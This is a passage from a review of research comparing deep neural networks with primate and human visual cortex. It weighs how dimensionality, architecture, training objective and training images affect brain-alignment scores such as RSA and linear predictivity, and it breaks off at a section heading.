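The sceptics have the stronger argument on the narrow question of what a score proves. Most of the replies defend networks as a way of stating and testing theories. The confound argument doesn't challenge that use, but it does cast doubt on the inference from a score to a shared cause. Bowers and colleagues point out that even when two networks differ in only one respect, comparing them doesn't show which properties of the images produced the difference in score. Researchers therefore have to control the images as well as the networks before they can credit architecture with making a network more brain-like.

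### Networks with more dimensions predict better

Linear predictivity may also favour networks that simply have more to offer the regression. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this with effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of principal components that carry substantial variance:

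$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance along component *i*. Three components that each have a variance of 1 give an effective dimensionality of 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, it drops to 100/66, or about 1.5, because one component dominates.

They calculated this number for 568 layers of convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, from the layers' responses to 10,000 photographs. The networks differed in objective, training images and depth, and some were untrained. They then used each layer to predict the responses of 168 recording sites in macaque IT to held-out images. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT better. This was also true among layers at the same depth, and within the untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks separately. The same trend appeared with RSA, and in fMRI responses from a human area involved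 in recognising objects. It was weaker in most earlier areas and absent in the monkey V1 data, which were responses to simple texture images.

A network could predict brain responses better simply because it encodes more dimensions of its input, as a simplified case shows. Suppose natural images vary in *N* equally important directions, and a brain response follows one direction chosen at random. A network that encodes *k* of the *N* directions will capture, on average, *k*/*N* of the response's variance. With *N* at 1,000, a network that encodes 50 directions captures 5% and one that encodes 500 captures 50%, although neither resembles the brain in any specific way. In Elmoznino and Bonner's own simulations, higher-dimensional networks also predict the brain better when networks differ a lot in dimensionality and have at least a moderate tendency to share dimensions with the brain. The simulations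 imply that this would happen even if the brain's code had few dimensions.

If this happens in real networks, differences in score that seem to come from the objective could come from dimensionality instead. Training tends to raise effective dimensionality, and training on varied photographs raises it more than training on indoor scenes. Elmoznino and Bonner conclude that the richness of a network's representations explains its success better than the details of its task or training images.

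However, they don't present the finding as a flaw in the measure. In another test, they trained a simple classifier on a network's fixed responses to learn 50 new categories from 50 pictures each. Networks with higher effective dimensionality did much better. Animals also have to learn categories they have never met, so brains and good networks might share high-dimensional representations. The correlation with IT can't show whether higher dimensionality makes a network more brain-like or only gives the regression more dimensions to fit with.

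They also warn against comparing effective dimensionality across architectures, because details such as normalisation layers change it for reasons unrelated to learning. Conwell and colleagues (2024) also suspect that the fitted mapping is too flexible. They tested a more varied set of networks and found no relation between dimensionality and how well the networks predict brain responses.

### Local and global dimension

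A study from 2026 complicates the picture. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found that networks predict the human visual cortex better when their dimension is lower. They measured something different, though. Their estimate concerns the immediate neighbourhood of each image *z* in the space of a network's responses:

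$$m(z)=\frac{K-1}{\sum_{j<K}\left(\log d_K-\log d_j\right)}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance from *z* to its *j*th nearest neighbour, and *K* is the size of the neighbourhood. On a line, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows in proportion to that distance, while on a flat surface it grows with the square of the distance, so most neighbours lie near the edge of the neighbourhood. If the three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is about 1. If they lie at 2, 2.8 and 4, it is about 1.9.

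One kind of dimension can rise while the other falls. A thread wound through a room is one-dimensional up close but extends in three dimensions as a whole. In the same way, a network's responses could vary along many directions across all photographs but along only a few among similar ones.

Yu and colleagues used fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Networks with lower local dimension predicted the brain better, resembled other networks more and classified ImageNet pictures more accurately. The relation weakened as the neighbourhood size *K* grew, and it did not appear for measures of global dimension. This doesn't directly contradict Elmoznino and Bonner. Yu and colleagues also reduced every network to its 300 largest components before the regression, which limits the advantage of a very rich layer.

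The newer result makes it harder to dismiss alignment as a result of having many dimensions, because the networks that align better with the brain have lower local dimension. But local dimension also falls as networks and their training sets grow, and it correlates with accuracy as well as alignment. These correlations don't show whether lower local dimension causes better alignment or only accompanies it in larger, more accurate networks.

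### Do layers match areas in the right order?

The usual answer to the worry about dimensionality is that layers match brain areas in the right order. If high dimensionality were enough for a regression to fit well, the layer with the highest dimensionality should predict every area best. Effective dimensionality tends to rise with depth, so that should be one of the deepest convolutional layers. But in the macaque studies described earlier, the layer that best predicted V4 came before the one that best predicted IT.

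The answer has some force, but the finding it relies on is inconsistent. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam did not find the order in their new fMRI data. Ren and Bashivan found that, for many sites in V4, the first layer of ResNet-50 predicted responses to object pictures almost as well as the best layer. The best layer also changed with the images, and was on average 1.29 layers later for the abstract patterns. When many layers score nearly the same, picking the highest can make small differences look like an order.

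The match between the order of layers and the order of brain areas could even result from dimensionality. Elmoznino and Bonner fitted single-peaked curves to each area's scores and found that the best-predicting dimensionality seemed to be higher in V2 than in V1, and higher in IT than in V4. If each area is best predicted at a particular dimensionality, and dimensionality rises with depth, then layers would line up with areas even if their features differed from the brain's. They call this an intriguing possibility. The order of the layers is therefore evidence that networks share some broad progression with the ventral stream, but only weak evidence that they share its particular features.

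### Very different networks that score the same

A measure can support a causal explanation only if it distinguishes networks that differ in the supposed cause. Höfling and colleagues tested this with 47 networks and fMRI recordings from ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second videos. Twenty-six of the networks were ResNet-50s from Taskonomy. The others included convolutional networks and transformers trained to name objects or actions, match pictures with captions, fill in missing parts of videos, or reconstruct the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

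To decide which networks tied, they drew random groups of ten from the ten people, allowing repeats, and averaged each network's score over each group. This gave a 95% confidence interval for the best network's average score. They counted any network whose average fell inside that interval as effectively equivalent to the best one.

Most areas had several such networks. V-JEPA 2, a family of self-supervised video models, had the highest scores overall on both RSA and linear predictivity. Two versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, scored almost as high, as did a transformer trained on three-dimensional geometry. One CLIP model was a ResNet-50 and the other a transformer. These networks have different architectures, objectives and training data, so their similar scores do little to show which of these matters.

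Rankings also depend on which recordings are used. Bowers and colleagues report that networks' Brain-Score results on two sets of V1 recordings correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first set, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, placing it outside the top 110.

With only ten people, a tie may mean that the data are too noisy to separate two networks. The procedure also does not account for every network being tested on the same ten people. If some people's recordings are cleaner, every network scores higher for them, which widens the interval even if each person's data rank the networks in the same order. Comparing the networks within each person might break some of the ties.

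The measures can detect large differences in training but do poorly at ranking the strong networks. The Taskonomy networks consistently scored below all the others, even though they shared a ResNet-50 design with one of the best networks, the smaller CLIP model. Something about the Taskonomy networks' training, which used only indoor scenes and often narrow tasks, must have lowered their scores.

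Defenders of convergence also reply that good networks should tie, because under the contravariance principle networks that succeed at a hard task should resemble one another and the brain. Höfling and colleagues answer that the scores are too low for this argument, since far more systems could match the brain moderately than closely. They suggest that moderate scores reflect general-purpose features that any system picks up from the regularities of natural scenes, while the systems' underlying computations can still differ. If so, the ties are real, and they favour the natural-image account more than the one based on architecture and objective. The study didn't test this suggestion.

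### Stricter tests

The critics propose using animals or people to set the standard. The NeuroAI Turing Test of Feather and colleagues requires a network to match brains as well as they match one another. This gives the scores a meaningful scale, but the test can't separate two networks that both pass, and it is only as strict as the similarity measure it uses. In the video data, the best networks reached that standard under linear predictivity partly because one person's noisy recordings predict another's poorly. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the average of the other nine people's recordings, which predicted much better, may be a more meaningful target.

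Thobani and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the measure more carefully. Their method starts from inter-animal transforms, which are mappings that convert one animal's responses into another's. A suitable mapping must be flexible enough to match the same brain area in two animals, and strict enough not to match different areas. Researchers can then use the same kind of mapping to compare networks with brains. This addresses the complaint that regression is too flexible, because the measure has been tested on real brains instead of chosen arbitrarily.

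Höfling and colleagues add a test of relations between areas, alignment pattern analysis. It starts from the idea that a good model of V1 should predict V1 well and later areas progressively worse, as V1 itself does. For a network layer or brain area $\phi$, the alignment pattern is its list of scores against all *N* visual areas of a person:

$$\alpha(\phi)=\big[M(\phi,\psi_1),\,M(\phi,\psi_2),\,\dots,\,M(\phi,\psi_N)\big]$$

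$M$ is the chosen measure, such as RSA, and $\psi_1$ to $\psi_N$ are the areas. The researchers calculate this list for V1 in one person against all the areas of another person, calculate it again for a network layer, and correlate the two lists. Invented numbers for four areas show how it can separate two networks that tie on V1:

| Area | One person's V1 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
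| V1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| V4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Face area | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Correlation with the person's pattern | | above 0.99 | −0.84 |

Both networks score 0.8 on V1, but network B predicts the face area even better than it predicts V1, so it can't be a model of V1 in particular.

In the real data, each area's pattern was very similar from person to person and different from those of other areas. As a check, Höfling and colleagues compared the patterns with the density of nerve-fibre connections between areas, which other researchers had estimated from scans of 1,065 people. The patterns matched the connection densities better than chance in six areas, including V1, V2 and V3. The patterns in those areas probably reflect something about how the brain is organised, but the evidence is weaker for later areas, such as those in the ventral stream.

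No network reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The networks with the best ordinary scores were often not the best at reproducing the patterns, and the V-JEPA models matched the patterns of most areas poorly. For most areas, few networks were equivalent to the best on both criteria.

A network can fail this test because a single layer has enough features to predict V1, V4 and the face area. Such a layer would be useful for predicting brain activity but would not be a model of any one of those areas. Höfling and colleagues make this distinction, and recommend ordinary scores for choosing predictive tools. Their test still uses RSA or regression to compute each entry in a pattern, so a confound in the videos could distort the whole pattern. The test narrows the set of candidate networks, but it doesn't show which feature of their design or training made them pass.

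### Have better networks become worse models of IT?

In 2014 Yamins and colleagues found that networks which recognised objects better also predicted IT better. In April 2025 Linsley, Feng and Serre reported in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this relationship had reversed, which is the most awkward finding for the explanation by task. Linsley and Serre had pointed out the trend in 2023 in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, their reply to Bowers and colleagues.

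Their first evidence came from Brain-Score, which includes the IT recordings that Yamins and colleagues had used. Alignment with IT rose with accuracy until networks classified about 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, then fell as accuracy rose further. At the peak, the best-aligned networks explained about half of the variance in the neural responses. The trend lines follow the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy, not the typical network.

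Networks on Brain-Score come from anonymous submitters, so the team also tested hundreds of networks from a standard public library. They used recordings from the rear part of IT, made while monkeys looked at different points in natural scenes. Alignment again rose and then declined. About 30% of the networks recognised objects as accurately as people, and four were more accurate. One of these four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

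The team then looked for design features associated with better alignment. Among the less accurate networks, ImageNet accuracy and training set size both were. Among the more accurate ones, none of the features the team examined explained the differences in alignment, including the number of layers, the number of weights, the variety of the training data and the choice between convolutional network and transformer. This comparison therefore shows no effect of architecture or objective among strong networks, though small effects could easily have gone unnoticed because the networks differed in many ways at once.

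Linsley and colleagues suspect that recent networks recognise objects differently from people. They used ClickMe, an online game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that help to identify an object, and compared the parts people chose with those that most influenced each network's answer. As networks became more accurate, their agreement with people rose and then fell. Some of the newer networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

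As a remedy, they also trained networks to name objects while basing their answers on the parts that people had highlighted. This change of objective made the networks' decisions more human-like and improved their match with IT, as neuroconnectionists would predict. But the new objective depended on a large supply of human judgements, so the result doesn't show that object recognition alone leads to brain-like features.

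Newer comparisons have not found the decline, at least for human fMRI. Yu and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict activity in the Natural Scenes Dataset better. They also cite several earlier studies in which alignment improved as networks and training sets grew. In the video data of Höfling and colleagues, recent large models had the highest ordinary scores.

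The two sets of results may both be right. Linsley and colleagues mostly used recordings from small groups of neurons in monkeys, while each fMRI voxel pools many neurons, so fine differences between networks could average out. A positive correlation across a whole collection of networks also doesn't rule out a decline among the most accurate ones. And the V-JEPA models led the ordinary rankings but reproduced the brain's cross-area patterns badly, which shows that a network can get better at predicting brain activity without becoming a better model of the brain. Scoring one collection of networks against both kinds of recording, with the same regression and the same images, would show whether the decline comes from the choice of networks or the type of recording.

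## What happens when only the architecture or the objective changes

Off-the-shelf networks usually differ in more than one respect. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, predicts high-level visual cortex better than networks trained on ImageNet labels, even when both are ResNet-50s. Learning from language or training on more images could explain this gap equally well, because CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of images and the ImageNet networks on about 1.2 million. Raugel and colleagues point out this confound, which affects most rankings of off-the-shelf networks.

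A controlled comparison changes one factor and keeps the others the same. Let $S(a,o,D)$ be the alignment of a network with architecture $a$ that learned objective $o$ from training images $D$. The effect of replacing architecture $a_1$ with $a_2$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{arch}}=S(a_2,o,D)-S(a_1,o,D)$$

The effect of the objective is defined the same way, with the architecture $a$ and the training data $D$ fixed. Each result holds only for the values the researcher fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convolutional network scores 0.30 and a transformer 0.15 after learning from a few thousand pictures, and that they score 0.45 and 0.44 after a few million. The difference between architectures is 0.15 with the smaller training set and 0.01 with the larger one, so a single comparison can be badly misleading.

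It is hard to isolate the effect of architecture or objective. Transformers and convolutional networks usually need different training schedules. Many self-supervised objectives need altered copies of each image, so switching to one of them changes the training images too. Two copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights also get slightly different scores, so a small gap between two designs may be due to chance.

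### Nine architectures with the same objective

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine convolutional networks trained to name ImageNet objects on nearly identical training sets. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million weights. The brain data were fMRI recordings from 24 people who saw 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places.

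The team used RSA, but in two forms. In one they took each layer as it was. In the other they reduced the layer to its 100 largest principal components and gave each component its own weight, to make the layer's dissimilarities as close as possible to those in human IT. They fitted these weights on some people and pictures and scored the result on others. In both forms they also fitted a weight for each layer, so that every network gave a single score. The averages across the nine networks, as shares of the explainable variance, were:

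| | Components as they were | Components reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained to name objects | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Training and reweighting each improved the networks' match to IT a little, but combining them improved it much more. Storrs and colleagues infer that training on object recognition gives networks features that are important in IT, but not in the same proportions.

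Reweighting also removed the differences between architectures. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by clearly more than people differ from one another, and afterwards none did. Deeper networks matched the brain no better than shallow ones, and neither did networks that recognised objects more accurately. The same analysis of V1 gave similar results.

The architectures may learn the same features in different amounts. Alternatively, reweighting may be flexible enough to hide real differences, as the sceptics would expect. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, partly because they are noisy. One person's dissimilarities correlated with those of other people at only about 0.4, so "as similar as two people" is not a demanding standard here. All nine networks were convolutional, so the study doesn't show what happens without convolution.

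In a workshop paper, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, Conwell and colleagues (2021) compared 72 networks, including transformers and MLP-Mixers, with fMRI activity in 16 regions of the human visual system. Whether a network used convolution made very little difference to how well it matched the brain activity. The training task made a clear difference, and networks trained to categorise objects or trained by self-supervision did relatively well in every region.

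### Conwell's 224 networks

The study that followed, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), is the largest test of this kind. The team assembled 224 networks and picked out groups that differed in one property while other factors stayed the same. An inductive bias is anything that inclines a learner towards some solutions over others, and here the term covers architecture, objective and training images. The team scored the networks using more than 1.8 billion regressions and 50,300 representational similarity analyses (RSA).

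Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain almost equally well. So did networks with qualitatively different objectives, such as contrastive learning from images alone and learning to match images with text. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

This is the most damaging single result for the neuroconnectionist explanation, because it comes from the kind of comparison that neuroconnectionists asked for. It doesn't quite show that architecture and objective are irrelevant. Conwell and colleagues also found that many networks with equally high scores had clearly different internal representations, which adds to their suspicion that the standard measures are too flexible. But the measures did detect a change of training pictures, so they should also have detected a change of architecture if it mattered as much, at least for the features they capture.

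The objective had clear effects in the 2021 Conwell study and almost none in the 2024 one, perhaps because the two studies compared different objectives. Matching two views of a photograph and matching a photograph with its caption both reward a network for representing what the photograph shows. A benchmark that also includes objectives with little to do with the content of a scene could show larger differences.

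The effect of training images also shows up more clearly under some measures than others. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares systems by the signals on which they would base a classification, and so ignores much of what regression and RSA measure. It found that 13 networks trained on larger or multimodal data sets were no closer to the brain than networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. However, a larger or richer data set isn't necessarily very different, and several hundred million web pictures may add little that matters for telling objects apart.

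### Architecture matters most when a network has learned little

Conwell and colleagues worked mostly with networks that others had already trained. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 from scratch, so they could see how the effect of architecture changed with the amount of training data. They used ResNets and EfficientNets (both convolutional), ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design), vision transformers, and CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network modelled on the ventral stream. Each network learned to name objects using all or part of ImageNet or EcoSet, an image collection built around the objects that matter most to people. The smallest subsets had one picture per category. Gokce and Schrimpf then scored the networks by linear predictivity on Brain-Score's recordings from V1, V2, V4 and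 IT.

Architecture made a large difference when models had little training. Untrained ResNets and EfficientNets already aligned fairly well with the brain, while ConvNeXts and transformers started low and needed many more images before their scores began to rise. CORnet-S aligned best when trained on small amounts of data. As the training sets grew, the architectures reached similar levels of alignment.

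The team summarised neural alignment with a curve:

$$S=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on training, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, and the best possible score is 1. The curve gives 0.30 when $C$ is a thousand, 0.42 at a million and 0.46 at a billion. Each thousandfold increase removes about two-thirds of the remaining distance to 0.48, which the curve never exceeds. By contrast, agreement with the pattern of errors primates make when recognising objects kept improving with scale.

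So the architectures converge on a score of less than half of what is possible. Even the best-trained networks fall well short of matching the visual cortex, and switching between standard architectures doesn't reduce the gap.

The objective similarly affected how quickly brain alignment improved, but not the level it approached. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, ViT-S, separately with labels and with two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and DINO. The ResNet-50's alignment improved at about the same rate under all three. When trained on labels, the transformer needed far more steps to reach a given alignment than it did with either self-supervised method. All the combinations approached the same plateau. Stopping training early would have made the objective seem very important for transformers and hardly important for ResNets.

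*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the analysis to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and humans, including fMRI, MEG and EEG (electrical activity measured on the scalp). Transformers again lagged behind CORnet-S when training data were scarce and could overtake it when data were plentiful. CLIP and the most recent versions of DINO reached comparable scores despite very different sizes and training sets.

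The early part of these curves gives neuroconnectionists some support. An animal doesn't learn from a billion pictures, so an architecture that gives a learner a head start could matter a great deal to a brain with limited experience. But this would explain only how quickly a system comes to resemble the visual cortex, not why such different systems come to resemble it at all.

### Learning without labels

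In 2014 Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte thought that a network needed labels to resemble IT. *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (Zhuang et al., 2021) helped overturn this view and make self-supervised learning a standard way to build brain-like models.

Konkle and Alvarez (2022) give a direct comparison in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*. Their self-supervised networks used contrastive learning, so they learned to match different views of the same picture. They compared these networks with counterparts trained on category labels, using people's fMRI responses to two sets of pictures. The table gives the percentage of explainable variance that each accounted for in early visual cortex and in the posterior and anterior parts of occipitotemporal cortex, the human region that includes IT:

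| Pictures | Training | Early visual | Posterior | Anterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects at various orientations | Without labels | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| Objects at various orientations | With labels | 82 | 91 | 87 |
| Inanimate objects | Without labels | 74 | 47 | 32 |
| Inanimate objects | With labels | 65 | 41 | 28 |

Removing the labels never changed the score by more than nine points, and the change usually favoured the network. Changing the pictures shown to the people changed the score by as much as 62 points. Both kinds of network looked like nearly perfect models of the anterior region on the first set of pictures and poor ones on the second.

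Networks trained without labels can resemble even the parts of the cortex that look most like products of labelling. Some regions of the human visual system respond mainly to faces, others to bodies or places. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that contrastive networks trained on a varied set of pictures develop units with the same preferences. These units also predicted the responses of face-selective regions better than a network trained only on faces did. An objective that seems tailored to a region can therefore do worse than a general one, at least when the network is trained on a narrower set of pictures.

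Self-supervision sometimes does better than labels. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, matched mouse visual cortex better after contrastive training on ImageNet than after training on labels. Contrastive training crops each picture at random, shifts its colours and sometimes turns it grey, and any of these alterations alone could have produced the improvement. In a control that many other studies lack, the researchers applied the same alterations while training an AlexNet on labels, and its match to the mouse recordings did not improve. The contrastive objective itself therefore seems to have made the difference. However, mice see much less sharply than primates do, and their visual cortex may have different purposes.

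A single score can also hide the effect of changing the objective. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) mapped the layers of many networks onto the human brain, voxel by voxel. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data had similar scores, yet their computations were arranged very differently across layers. CLIP's layers followed the order of the visual areas. Networks trained to classify or segment pictures did not follow that order consistently, and many networks lost it at larger sizes. A researcher who reports only the best layer's score for each area would miss these differences.

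### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Many neuroconnectionists expect a demanding objective to produce a more brain-like network. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by making the objective easier in steps while keeping the architecture, photographs and training procedure the same. Their networks learned to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000.

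They made the classes with the help of a network that somebody else had already trained, such as CLIP. They computed the principal components of its responses to all the photographs and split the photographs at the median of each component. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ classes, and the label of a photograph is

$$y=\sum_{j=1}^{n}2^{\,n-j}\,b_j$$

where $b_j$ is 1 if the photograph lies above the median on component $j$ and 0 otherwise. A photograph that lies above the median on the first and third of three components, and below it on the second, gets the label 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. Such a label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for one of 1,000 categories. CLIP's first component separated natural objects from manufactured ones.

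Mehta and Bonner trained three copies of each AlexNet-like network from different starting weights. They compared the networks by RSA with human ventral stream responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset and with IT recordings from two macaques. Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to the brain as the 1,000-class network in both species. Networks trained on eight classes that the researchers made by hand, from the distinctions between natural and artificial, small and large, and indoor and outdoor, also matched the 1,000-class network in the human ventral stream. The general pattern held for a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a transformer, although the team trained only one copy of each.

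Eight-class training did even better at matching human judgements of similarity. A network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched them more closely than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP. Networks that learned coarse classes from 10,000 photographs also matched human judgements better than the 1,000-class network trained on a million.

How strong a conclusion about the brain these results support depends on the measure. Under regression, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network from eight classes onwards but did not match it until 32. The difference between the measures makes sense if training on a few broad classes makes the distinctions between those classes the largest components of a network's responses. RSA gives large components more weight, while regression can find the same distinctions in the 1,000-class network even where they are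 small. But discarding detail does not fully explain the result, because Mehta and Bonner did not reproduce the coarse network's alignment when they cut the 1,000-class network's responses down to their leading components.

Coarse labels from a trained network also contain some of what that network learned. A three-bit label contains little information about any one photograph, but the boundaries between classes come from CLIP's training on hundreds of millions of pictures. The handmade classes partly address this concern. They did slightly worse than the CLIP-derived classes on both the brain and the behavioural data, so what CLIP learned may have helped.

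In one control, the objective mattered a great deal. Mehta and Bonner made another set of classes in the same way, but from the raw pixels, so that the labels reflected patterns of brightness and colour. Networks trained on these classes had the same architecture, saw the same photographs and solved a classification task of the same size, but they aligned less well with high-level cortex than an untrained network did.

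A network trained on a million natural photographs can end up less similar to IT than it was before training. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the natural-image account, in which exposure to photographs is enough. The number of distinctions the network learns hardly matters for its similarity to IT, but they have to concern what is in the picture. In early visual cortex the objective made little difference, and in macaque V1 the untrained network was the best match.

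### Learning from captions

If content is what matters, an objective with more of it might do better still. A category label omits most of what a scene contains, such as the setting and what people are doing. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, passed human-written captions of photographs through MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists predicted activity across the higher visual areas of people who saw the photographs, although MPNet had never processed an image.

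The researchers then trained recurrent convolutional networks to produce the right list from the photograph alone, and trained a second set to name the categories of the objects in it. Both sets had the same architecture, 48,000 photographs and ten random starting points. Under RSA, the caption-trained networks matched a wide range of higher visual areas significantly better than the category-trained networks did. The researchers found the same result with a ResNet-50.

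Categories could be read out from the caption-trained networks about as well as from the category-trained ones, but captions could not be read out as well from the category-trained networks. So the richer objective seems to have added information without losing information about categories. The caption-trained networks also outscored almost all of 13 well-known models, each trained on more than a million pictures. To rule out the 48,000 photographs as the cause, the team checked that category training on them gave no advantage over category training on the much larger EcoSet.

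This is the clearest evidence from the controlled comparisons that the objective matters, but it is easy to over-interpret as evidence about language. Scrambling the words of a caption left MPNet's list almost unchanged, with an average correlation of 0.91, so grammar can't explain the benefit. The people in the scanner were doing a memory task and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have described the scenes to themselves. MPNet's lists also contain knowledge from a huge amount of text, so this objective adds extra data indirectly, as CLIP-derived classes do.

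*Monkey See, Model Knew* tests the idea that the human visual system is aligned with language. The researchers compared how well networks trained on pictures, text or both predicted the ventral stream's responses to the same 1,000 captioned photographs in four people and six macaques. The patterns of success and failure were markedly similar in the two species. Since macaques have no language, a language model's ability to predict visual cortex isn't evidence that language shaped it. A more likely explanation is that captions mention the things in a scene that are useful for any primate's visual system to represent, such as animals, food and places.

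The caption result favours a richer objective and the eight-class result a much poorer one, but the two may be compatible. Doerig and colleagues varied the kind of information in the target, while Mehta and Bonner varied how finely the target divides the pictures. The studies also differed in the amount of training. Nobody has yet trained the same architecture on the same photographs with coarse classes and with captions. That comparison would show whether the extra content of a caption still helps when there are many training pictures.

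### Objectives for other parts of the visual system

Most of this evidence concerns the areas that support object recognition, and the best objective may differ in other areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that networks trained on tasks that depend on the meaning of the picture matched V4 best, even though V4 lies in the middle of the ventral stream.

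The training objective seems to matter more in the dorsal stream, which runs towards the top of the brain and deals with motion and space, than it does in IT. *STSBench* describes work by Mineault and colleagues, who compared video networks trained to recognise actions with one trained to estimate the viewer's own movement. They concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. This comparison is less controlled than the one in IT, however, because the networks probably learned from different films. A network can learn to estimate self-motion only from films in which the camera's movement is known.

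Gokce and colleagues cite earlier findings that video models can outperform still-image models, especially in brain areas selective for motion. An account based on tasks would predict this because still-image models never have to process movement, and an account based on images would predict it because they never see any. The way to separate the two accounts is to train video networks on the same films with different objectives, as the temporal prediction study did on a small scale.

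### How large the effects are

The effects in these studies are difficult to compare because each study uses its own scale. The 2026 scaling study allows the best comparison because it reports the effects of several kinds of change in the same unit. That unit is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses as a share of the noise ceiling, averaged over recordings from monkeys and people.

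| What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Network size, from a small to a large transformer | 0.529 | 0.539 |
| Objective, adding prediction of brain recordings to object naming | 0.529 | 0.535 |
| Mapping from network to brain, from a separate linear fit per person to a more flexible one shared across people | 0.516 | 0.527 |

The second row is surprising because the objective there included predicting brain activity, which ought to be the most favourable objective possible, yet the average score rose by only about 0.006. The improvement is real, since it was consistent and often appeared on recordings that the network had not learned from. Gokce and colleagues found no sign that it was levelling off as they added recordings, so a much larger set might raise the score further. The convolutional networks gained little or nothing from the same objective.

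Changing the training images can have a larger effect. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks trained on photographs of places fell below the alignment curve for ImageNet and EcoSet, and that training on handwritten digits barely improved alignment. They also estimated that most of any increase in a computing budget should go to more images, and much less to a bigger network.

The number of brain responses available for fitting the mapping had the largest effect in the 2026 study, larger than any property of the network. In every set of recordings, alignment rose by a roughly constant amount each time this number doubled. The choice of recordings matters even more than the choice of mapping. With linear fits, the score was 0.80 for one set of macaque recordings and 0.25 for one set of human EEG recordings.

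For four of the six sets in this analysis, the fitted curve would eventually reach a perfect score with enough data. That is a long extrapolation and may well be wrong. If it is even roughly right, much of the gap between today's networks and the noise ceiling comes from a shortage of brain data, which leaves less for a better architecture or objective to explain. Sceptics would also have another argument, because if an ordinary network can score almost perfectly on a measure, a more brain-like one can't score much higher.

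## What happens when the training images change

If the structure of natural images explains why networks resemble the brain, networks trained on other images should align with it less well. Conwell and colleagues found that training images mattered more than architecture or objective, which fits this prediction but doesn't show which property of the images matters. Any images of the physical world might do, because nearly all of them contain edges, textures and smooth surfaces. The images might instead have to show the world that people live in, with its faces, rooms and animals. Or a network might learn more from a larger collection, whatever the images show. Researchers can start to separate these possibilities by changing the images while keeping the architecture and objective the same.

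### Objects, places and faces

Konkle and Alvarez ran an early experiment of this kind in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, which also compared training with and without labels. Their training objective works on any collection of pictures, whereas a network that learns to name things needs a new set of labels for each collection. The method makes five altered copies of each picture, and an AlexNet turns each copy into a list of 128 numbers. Training pulls the five lists towards their average and pushes them away from the lists for the 4,096 most recent pictures.

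Researchers trained a baseline network on ImageNet and five others on different collections: a second set of object photographs, a set of places, 3.1 million close-up photographs of faces, a mixture of all three subjects matched in size to ImageNet, and the same mixture with about three times as many pictures. They compared the networks with people's fMRI responses by combining the two standard measures. For each voxel, they fitted a regression from the network's units. They used these regressions to predict the pattern of response to each picture, then correlated the dissimilarities between the predicted patterns with those between the measured patterns.

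Changing the training images made very little difference. The average change from the baseline was under 0.044 on the correlation scale, and tripling the size of the mixture had no notable effect either. Only the network trained on faces alone fell clearly short. It was significantly worse than the baseline at capturing how higher visual areas respond to objects at various orientations. In the anterior region, it matched the baseline on a second set of pictures, which showed inanimate objects. But the label-free networks did poorly there in any case, so unsuitable training images had less room to lower the score.

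Konkle and Alvarez conclude that most natural input contains the relationships a network needs to capture these brain responses. Their results are good evidence that the choice among ordinary photographs hardly matters. They are weaker evidence about photographs in general, because all of these pictures show things that people found interesting enough to photograph, and the brain data covered only 40 pictures in one experiment and 72 in the other. Chen and Bonner's small comparison of four networks has the same limitation.

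### Pictures chosen for what people talk about

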